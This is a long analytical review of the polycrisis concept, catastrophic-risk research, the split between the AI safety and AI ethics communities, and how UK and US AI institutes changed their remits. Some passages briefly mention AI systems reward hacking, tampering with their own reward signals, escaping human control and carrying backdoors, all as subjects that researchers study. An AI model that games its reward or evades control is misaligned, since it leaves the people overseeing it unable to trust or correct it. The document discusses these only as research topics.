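A "polycrisis" is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more harm than they would separately. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne-Brigitte Kern used the word in 1993, and the historian Adam Tooze popularized it some thirty years later, after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It was widely used at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. In an interview with the Forum, Tooze traced the present situation to the 1970s, when the Club of Rome was promoting its problematique.

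The two ideas have a lot in common. *Polycrisis*, a Cascade Institute essay defending the term, cites the scholars Mathew Davies and Christopher Hobson, who argue that trying to solve one crisis can worsen another, as when growing more food means burning more fossil fuel. They add that people disagree about which crisis is most urgent and what would count as solving it, a point the Bariloche modellers could have made to the MIT team in 1971.

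Many readers found the word "polycrisis" empty. *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet*, from Unpopular Front, describes a first impression of it as "a fancy way to say 'lotta stuff going on!'", but allows that this might be too harsh. The historian Niall Ferguson called it "just history happening". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites sceptics with a more practical complaint. They do not want policymakers to use the word as an excuse for problems without making a real effort to find new ways of solving them.

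Davies and Hobson give this complaint some support. The Cascade Institute points out that they propose no action and recommend staying with "the ambivalence and discomfort of the present moment". Davies and Hobson worry that people who rush to act will fall back on familiar but obsolete ideas. Their advice is reasonable for scholars, but a finance minister has to present a budget even if she feels ambivalent.

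Defenders of the word "polycrisis" reply that it is vague because people have used it carelessly, and that researchers should work out how crises affect each other. Lawrence (2022), in *'Polycrisis' may be a buzzword*, argues that we have little hope of escaping these connected crises without thinking more carefully about what the term means. Researchers who take this approach distinguish three ways crises can become connected. One stress can hit several systems, as when a drought reduces both harvests and hydroelectric power. One crisis can set off another, as when a war cuts grain exports and food prices rise in distant countries. Or two crises can worsen each other, as when debt forces a government to cut spending on public order and the resulting unrest deepens its debt.

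These distinctions suggest different policies. Grain reserves might stop the domino effect from a war but would not keep the turbines running in a drought. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has some sympathy for the concept but, according to e-mc2.gr's *What is this era of calamity we're in*, thinks the powerful feedbacks its proponents assume may not exist. Crises can also relieve each other. A recession, for example, reduces demand for energy, which may ease a gas shortage.

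Research can answer Drezner's objection case by case. Some of this research is under way for the Sustainable Development Goals, where network studies have found many connections between targets. *Public health and integrated governance across the sustainable development goals beyond 2030* notes that these connections vary with a country's income, its circumstances and the indicators that researchers choose. A government could therefore go wrong by using another country's map of these connections. Even a good map would not settle who has to act on it, which was also the difficulty with Özbekhan's plan.

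### Research on global catastrophic risk

Over the past two decades, some researchers have tried to study the worst dangers together, under the name global catastrophic risk or existential risk. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, a review in *Earth System Dynamics*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) examined how far this work connects the fields it draws on. They collected all 3,437 documents in OpenAlex, an open research catalogue, that mention either term.

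The reviewers then used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources. A shared source counts for less if many other documents cite it. If 500 documents in the collection cite a book, it adds 1/500 of a point to the similarity score of any two of them, while a report that only two documents cite adds half a point to theirs. A program grouped the documents by these scores, and the reviewers removed groups that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as a risk to one patient.

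Ten clusters remained, among them AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, and food security after a disaster. All ten overlap at least a little in what they cite. The cluster of founding texts overlaps most with climate change and AI, and climate change is the most evenly connected to the rest. The food researchers are a good example of joining fields, because their work on how to feed people applies after either a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.

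Some of the overlap may be shallow. Jehn and colleagues think that many papers link back to the founding texts by citing their definitions, and two authors who quote the same definition may not have learned anything from each other. Around half of the documents had no connection to the main group, but this is partly due to missing reference lists in the catalogue and the unrelated uses of "existential risk", so it does not show that half of the field is isolated.

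The most surprising gap is nuclear war, which has no cluster even though fear of it helped inspire the field. Ecological collapse and asteroids are also largely missing. All three have older research communities that rarely use the newer terms, so a search for those terms misses their work. The gap is therefore partly a result of the method, but it also shows that decades of work on nuclear war have not become part of the literature meant to cover catastrophes in general. AI, by contrast, accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, even though much technical work on AI safety appears on online forums that the catalogue does not include.

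Jehn and colleagues call the field "partially isolated". It has its own institutes and a fairly small group of prolific authors, and about 60% of its publications come from the United States and Britain. Attention within the field also seems to be limited. In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose while every other cluster stayed level or shrank, perhaps because people already in the field had changed subjects.

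The reviewers are mostly specialists in the field, and one of them, Luke Kemp, also worked on the Cambridge map of catastrophic risks. They recommend workshops across the clusters and closer ties with older disciplines. They also suggest new conferences and possibly a new journal, since no existing journal covers the whole subject. A new journal would make it easier for someone who studies volcanoes to find work on pandemics. But it might also lead authors to stop publishing where volcanologists and epidemiologists would read them, and Jehn and colleagues concede that an interdisciplinary field may do better to publish in other fields' journals.

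## The split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

Many people who study AI's harms do not describe their work as research on catastrophic risk. The AI safety and AI ethics communities come from different academic traditions, and their long-running disagreement became a public quarrel in 2023.

### Two traditions and a public quarrel

Modern AI safety started with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might escape their control and cause their extinction. In 2016, machine-learning researchers turned some of this worry into an engineering agenda in the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the paper's five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another was how people can supervise a system when they cannot check all of its work. Effective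 altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, also influenced the field. It treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority.

AI ethics came from research on biased algorithms, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, were first held that year.

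*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how the two communities tend to explain failures differently. When an AI system does harm, safety researchers often blame an objective its designers specified badly, while ethics researchers more often blame the unequal society behind the data and ask whose interests the system serves.

People in AI safety generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics have generally thought this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues consider this factual disagreement one of the root differences between the two groups, because it affects how urgent the problem looks, how much money it deserves and whether the people who worry about it seem sincere.

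In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he was leaving Google to criticise the industry freely. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) records that he told CNN his worries were different from Gebru's, which he said were not "existentially serious". Later that month, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

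In June Gebru replied that such warnings were a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI. The journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article critical of the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Each side had older grievances. Ethics researchers saw the safety community as a small, wealthy and mostly male group with little experience of the harms it was ranking. Some had suffered professionally for raising problems at companies that later spent heavily on safety researchers' concerns. Safety researchers complained that their critics answered them with insults, and that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable AI was futile. But both sides distrusted the companies, wanted stronger regulation and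 supported many of the same proposals.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom, because a quarrel among a few well-known people is weak evidence about thousands of their colleagues. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, mostly general meetings on machine learning or language processing. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

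Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by its keywords. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. The split was 44.6% pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers, then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, including only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

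Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They also counted the steps between authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.

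The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the divide is "not merely rhetorical but structural", and that contact across it depends on a few researchers.

### How well the figures hold up

The keyword lists sort researchers only roughly. "Transparency" is an ethics term, but "AI transparency" is a safety term. "Testing", "validation" and "human feedback" are also safety terms, so a fairness study that mentions validation could count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller checked the language model's decisions against human judgement and found close agreement, but they used the model mainly to remove irrelevant papers. The labels given to researchers still depended on the keywords.

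Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% are mixed, meaning they have used the vocabulary of both fields. This is a smaller share than chance would produce, so authors do specialise. If they picked their papers at random from the whole collection, 59% of those with exactly two papers would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), and the share would be higher for those with more.

The 83.1% figure is hard to interpret because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. The shared paper would count towards both their scores and make at least one of them mixed. If the study had compared only pure authors, the figure would have been 100%. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned each mixed author to one side, presumably the one whose terms that author matched more often.

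Their other percentages support this reading. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own group. These figures imply about 36 collaborations between the two groups and 77 within ethics for every 100 within safety. With no third group, 177 of the 213 collaborations, or 83.1%, would be within a group.

If the two groups are of similar size, random pairing would put people from the same group together in about half of all collaborations, so the study's figure of 83.1% is well above chance. But the method inflates this figure because it labels authors using the same collaborations it is trying to classify. Suppose two people have two papers each, including one safety paper they wrote together. That paper alone makes each of them half a safety author. Comparing the result with shuffled labels does not correct for this,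 because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the collaborations. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only papers that the other did not help write.

The finding about brokers mostly reflects the fact that a small number of prolific people connect almost everybody in this network, whatever subjects they work on. With the labels shuffled, the best-connected 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the paths. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the share carried by the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero once they removed 100 leading authors, but it fell to zero in the shuffled network as well. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so removing 100 authors probably removed all of them.

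The step counts have a similar problem. This table gives the share of pairs who could reach each other within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author was slightly more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author, probably because ethics researchers work in smaller or more scattered teams and are harder for anyone to reach. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a group was no longer statistically significant.

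The 21.5% benchmark is also questionable. With two groups of similar size, the three observed figures for five steps average only about 18%. The shuffled comparison therefore seems to include other, better-connected people, probably the mixed authors.

Some of the study's conclusions still hold. Most papers at these conferences use the terms of one field, and researchers tend to write with people who share their subject, as they do in many sciences. The figures do not show that the two communities are unusually far apart or that a few brokers keep them in contact. They also leave out journals, most company reports and the safety community's online forums. Researchers who never write a paper together may still read each other's work or be friends.

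Researchers' own accounts are also mixed. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers, of whom 77 identified with more than one area of research, but those in technical areas collaborated across disciplines least. Most participants were recruited through a conference intended to bring safety and ethics together, so they were probably more open to the other side than their colleagues. Even in this group, one interviewee said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another found the attempts to bring the two sides together superficial.

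Some of the separation may have mundane causes, such as the cost of research. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to give up a roughly $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. A doctoral student with two years of funding left might avoid the methods common in AI ethics even with no opinion on the dispute.

### Shared problems and separate papers

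*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on AI safety found by November 2023, nearly all of them peer-reviewed, and sorts them into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with problems caused by noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing when its input is slightly corrupted. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some of those papers discuss extinction.

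The review argues that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, as in aviation or medicine, and that linking it too closely to extinction keeps out people who could contribute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) adds that a narrow definition would exclude experts on present harms from political debate about safety. Such a definition could also let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

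But the review's result depends partly on its search terms, which included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align". Someone who makes software robust to mislabelled data may never have thought of that work as AI safety. The review also leaves out the forums where people debate extinction at length. It therefore shows that a broad definition of safety includes much practical engineering, but it doesn't show what most self-described AI safety researchers worry about.

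In their later work on the divide, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including unpublished work from prominent laboratories. Only the ethics papers dealt with topics such as racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision, while catastrophic risk and AI agents that tamper with their own reward signals appeared only in the safety papers.

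They also found seven categories of risk that both fields study, among them systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two fields usually approach these risks differently. For example, an ethics researcher might ask whether someone who is refused a loan gets an explanation she can act on. A safety researcher might want to see enough of a model's inner workings to notice when it is about to do something dangerous. Progress on one of these questions could help with the other, but won't necessarily do so.

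Connections between problems are more worrying when a fix for one makes another worse, as when HFCs helped protect the ozone layer but warmed the climate. Researchers have found that some methods for reducing toxic language in AI models bias the models against marginalised groups. Others have proved that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Someone who works on only one of these aims could easily miss the effect on the other.

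Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also studied how papers in each field treat the other field. They used a language model to give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field's arguments and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They counted a score of 3 or 4 as high. Nineteen papers had no full text available, which left 3,536.

| Form of engagement | Engages with the other field's arguments | Combines the fields' concerns | Papers |
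| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores measure only how much a paper discusses the other field, so they cannot detect a refusal. Someone writing about mislabelled data has no particular reason to discuss racial justice, so most of the 95.4% may simply reflect specialisation. Still, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field, which is a lot for two fields that share seven kinds of risk.

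Fewer than 1% of these papers are confrontational (26 ethics papers and six safety papers). Reviewers may well remove insults before publication, and the scores are only moderately reliable. When the two researchers checked 272 papers, their initial scores agreed poorly with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the improved figure is not an independent check.

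Papers that engage with the other field tend to be about values. Roughly three in ten papers in both the bridging and the confrontational groups discuss moral reasoning, compared with one in ten disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers covers protecting AI systems against adversarial attacks, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. This leaves the technical conflicts between safeguards largely unexamined.

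### The argument that extinction is a distraction

The critics of 2023 objected to the science of extinction, and they also thought that talking about extinction did harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this "distraction argument" in steps. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to keep attention on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. Anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI is doing now, so talk of extinction does too.

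Swoboda and colleagues reply that the argument's first step assumes causes nobody has demonstrated. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. More investment could also pay for work on present problems. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's colleagues on the paper, is not neutral, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause. The objection is still sound, but it shows only that the argument lacks evidence.

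The distraction argument combines claims about public concern, research money and lawmakers' time, and one of these could be true while another is false. For example, a voter can worry about one problem without worrying less about another, but a foundation that spends money on one has less left for the other.

The best evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Two had only American participants, and the third had both British and American participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

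One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

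The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of present harms. The p-values are corrected for the number of hypotheses, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
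| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are increases, though only one is significant. The seventh comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction argument predicts. That fall only just misses significance, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. Judging from the third study's uncorrected p-value of 0.45, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small fall in perceived impact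 is still possible.

Participants in every group of the third study thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated both kinds of harm as about equal in impact if they occurred.

Because Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, their experiments tested whether the subject reduces concern about present risks, not whether news coverage of it displaces coverage of those risks. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software, and its readers then never learn about the software. The experiments also measured opinions after only five headlines, not after months of coverage. Hoes was suitably careful when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

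Extinction does not seem to have taken up much space in the news either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news coverage around the world, found that existential risks made up about 3.5% of the AI risks mentioned. This average could hide a few weeks in 2023 when the share was much higher, and one front-page warning may have more influence than several short reports on privacy. Even so, extinction is unlikely to have crowded out coverage of other risks.

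### Research money and lawmakers' time

The safety community has been well funded. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This created a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Ethics researchers have reason to envy this funding, but whether it reduced their own depends on what the donors would otherwise have supported. For example, a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets would not have funded research on facial recognition.

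Ford Foundation grants offer a partial check on whether talk of extinction drew money away from AI ethics. In 2021 the foundation, a major supporter of the field, gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League about $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's research institute also rose, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. These grants make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but they come from one foundation and do not show what ethics groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

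Researchers compete for people and influence as well as money. Ethics researchers complain that the safety community has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. A student who joins a safety laboratory cannot spend the same years studying discrimination, so the competition for students may be more direct than the competition for money. However, nobody knows how many of those students would otherwise have chosen AI ethics.

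The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has changed his mind about whether lawmakers are distracted. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as admitting that he was "wrong about the distraction argument", a conclusion he had reached more than a year before the experiments appeared. He thinks the argument has failed both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy. His main example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. He thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

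Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days later, is a better example for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with harms to society such as threats to democracy and fairness. The summit lasted only two days, so time spent on catastrophe did leave less for other harms. The British government argued that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms. That division of work is reasonable if those processes get enough attention.

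*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the opposite complaint, blaming AI ethics for making "safety" an unwelcome word in the Trump administration and among many members of Congress, who then become reluctant to hear about extinction. The evidence for this claim is no better than the evidence for the one it reverses, and one order and one summit are not enough to settle either. To test them, researchers would need to compare how much time legislators gave to each subject before and after the spring of 2023, and estimate how much they would have given anyway.

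### Whether warnings of extinction move people

Some people who worry about extinction now doubt that they should lead with it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. It suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between these messages and their own lives. Losing a job or watching a child become attached to a chatbot is much easier to imagine.

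*From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of research that tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This fits the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected, in which present harms seemed more likely than existential risk. But the researchers who tested the messages belong to organisations that campaign or advise on communication, and a person who responds well to a message may still not attend a meeting or write to a senator.

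*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that town meetings about data centres across the United States have had to move outdoors because so many people came, while the largest protests about AI safety have drawn far less interest. It also cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists whose staff co-wrote the message study. The survey found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners had been talking about it more.

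Neither comparison isolates the effect of the message. A data centre affects its neighbours' electricity bills and water, and the local council can refuse permission to build it, so people have a grievance and somebody to complain to. A resident worried about extinction has no equivalent local authority to complain to. Concern may have fallen because people tired of the warnings or because they got used to AI, and it might have fallen more steeply if campaigners had said nothing.

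Longer explanations may work better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about extinction. Beforehand, the median estimate of the risk from advanced AI was 50% if development continued unimpeded. Afterwards it was 70%, and 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. However, an audience that starts at 50% is not typical of the public, and the survey had no comparison group. The event shows that a willing audience can be persuaded in an evening, but campaigners on social media have far less time and cannot count on willing listeners.

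ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, is trying to reach a wider audience through online video creators. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". Trippenbach and colleagues would instead start with everyday concerns, and they expect the resulting pressure to help win structural measures against AI risks in general.

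It is doubtful that mobilising parents over chatbots will also reduce catastrophic risk. Campaigners may get a law about chatbots, and the parents may then reasonably stop campaigning. Such a law could help with catastrophic risk if it gave a regulator the power to inspect AI models or delay their release. A law that only set a minimum age for users would do nothing about an AI system that its developers could not control.

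## How governments and international bodies divide up AI

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, so one office would cover the main concerns of both the safety and the ethics communities. Fifteen months later, ministers renamed the institute and removed bias from its remit.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

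Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

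Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If the institute had never done much on bias, the announcement mainly withdrew a promise rather than ending existing work. The promise still mattered to people outside the institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who could not tell whether the government still had a plan for harms such as bias. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports a further objection that the country still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

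Kyle (2025) replied to part of this in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He said his department would continue to address bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. Bias therefore stayed in the same ministry, but the office that sees new models before the public does no longer covered it. Kyle also kept one of the safety community's central concerns, accepting that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

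On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency.

| | UK institute, February 2025 | US centre, June 2025 |
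| --- | --- | --- |
| Added or strengthened | Criminal misuse, with the Home Office; work with the defence ministry's laboratory | Comparing American and rival AI; looking for backdoors in foreign systems; resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | The word "safety"; the old institute's stated concern with individual rights |
| Kept | Testing of advanced models, including risks from the models themselves | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
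| Reason given | Protecting citizens, which would build public confidence and help growth | Ending "censorship and regulations" and supporting American innovation |

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the American change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The official text supports both readings. CAISI kept the voluntary tests, but it also has to defend American companies against foreign regulation, which gives it a reason to be lenient with them.

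The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It did not mention loss of control. CAISI staff could still study it, because these were only examples, but a danger that testers may see only in faint early signs is hard to demonstrate.

AI Now (2025), a research group critical of the large technology companies, interpreted the British change as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's later work is broader, and features a large experiment on how chatbots persuade people, which has little to do with weapons or hacking. The institute's ties to the security side of government have also grown. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the new vice-chair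 also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security.

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Some results still come out through partners, such as a benchmark for chemistry risks that the company Scale published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's joint work with the centre.

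The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had still not released it the next month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Civil-rights lawyers and union researchers could not check whether the tests covered any of their concerns.

Britain's institute has a different weakness, in that it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

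### Labour bodies and the testing of models

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where unions and employers vote alongside governments, studies AI through occupations. In May 2025 it estimated that one in four workers worldwide had a job with some exposure to generative AI. Its researchers started from nearly 30,000 work tasks and scored how far the technology could automate each one. Model testers also study what work AI can do, for instance by giving an AI agent a day's programming, but they start from a particular model, often before its release. Labour statisticians may therefore learn about a new ability months after the testers do.

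Labour ministries mostly deal with AI in the workplace. Spain's labour ministry negotiated a 2021 law with unions and employers that gives works councils the right to know the rules behind algorithms that affect hiring, dismissal and working conditions. The US Department of Labor published voluntary advice for employers in 2024. In July 2025 the White House asked the department, in its AI Action Plan, to set up a research hub on AI and the workforce.

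Unions use contracts and campaigns to influence how AI is used at work. After a 2023 strike, Hollywood writers won a contract requiring studios to tell them when material they are given comes from AI. In 2024, Britain's Trades Union Congress drafted its own bill on AI at work.

Labour bodies have very little part in testing advanced models. The Commerce Department's statement says CAISI's partners include the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It does not name the Department of Labor. The British announcement mentions the Home Office and the defence and cybersecurity agencies. Both lists are open-ended, so neither rules out contact with labour officials.

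The one partial exception was the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, a provisional member of a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute launched in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other groups. The consortium worked on guidelines, but the institute got access to unreleased models through separate agreements with the developers, which did not include the unions.

Unions have had a larger role in writing principles. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) records that trade unions helped choose the experts who prepared the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. Committees of government officials then revised and adopted the text.

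If an institute finds that an AI agent can replace most of a customer-service team, it has no duty to tell the labour ministry, and the ministry has no right to ask. Better communication between the two might not save the jobs, but it would give the ministry more time to prepare for their loss.

### What ethics bodies can require

The broadest international text on AI is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) count 193 states behind it. Its eleven policy areas include gender, the environment, health, and the economy and labour, and it also advises against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI systems. On paper, governments have already accepted a document that joins several of the concerns they handle separately at home.

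The agreement was hard to reach. Natorski describes how experts prepared a draft that governments then negotiated. Russia and Iran repeatedly tried to obstruct the talks because they wanted each state to keep control of its own AI rules. The result is a recommendation, so no court can enforce it against a government. UNESCO also works mainly with ministries of education, science and culture, which rarely control labour law or police budgets.

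Some national regulators have much stronger powers over a narrower subject. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. The authority had questioned the legal basis for using personal data in training and the lack of age checks. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and a way to object.

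Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to restrict ChatGPT, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023, although it knows far more about what such a model can do. The Italian authority had no mandate to ask whether ChatGPT might help somebody build a weapon. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model quickly could find that its experts had no power over the company and its regulator had no legal grounds to act.

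Equality bodies have a similar limitation. The EU AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights ask for the documents a company has to keep about a "high-risk" system, such as software for hiring or credit. This helps them investigate discrimination but gives them no general role in assessing the most capable models.

### Military and national-security exclusions

Three of the most prominent international arrangements on AI leave out military uses, in slightly different terms.

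| Text | What it leaves out | Limits of the exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Systems that also have a civilian purpose still have to comply |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | National defence entirely; parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security | National-security activities must still respect international law, including human rights |
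| UN scientific panel on AI (2025) | The military domain | The panel can still study civilian AI that people might misuse |

These exclusions depend on what people use AI for, and the same model can serve many purposes. If a company sells one general model to a bank and an army, the AI Act applies to the product on the civilian market and to the bank's use of it in lending, but not to the army's use of it to choose targets. A flaw that makes the model ignore instructions would worry both customers, but the Act would cover only the bank's use.

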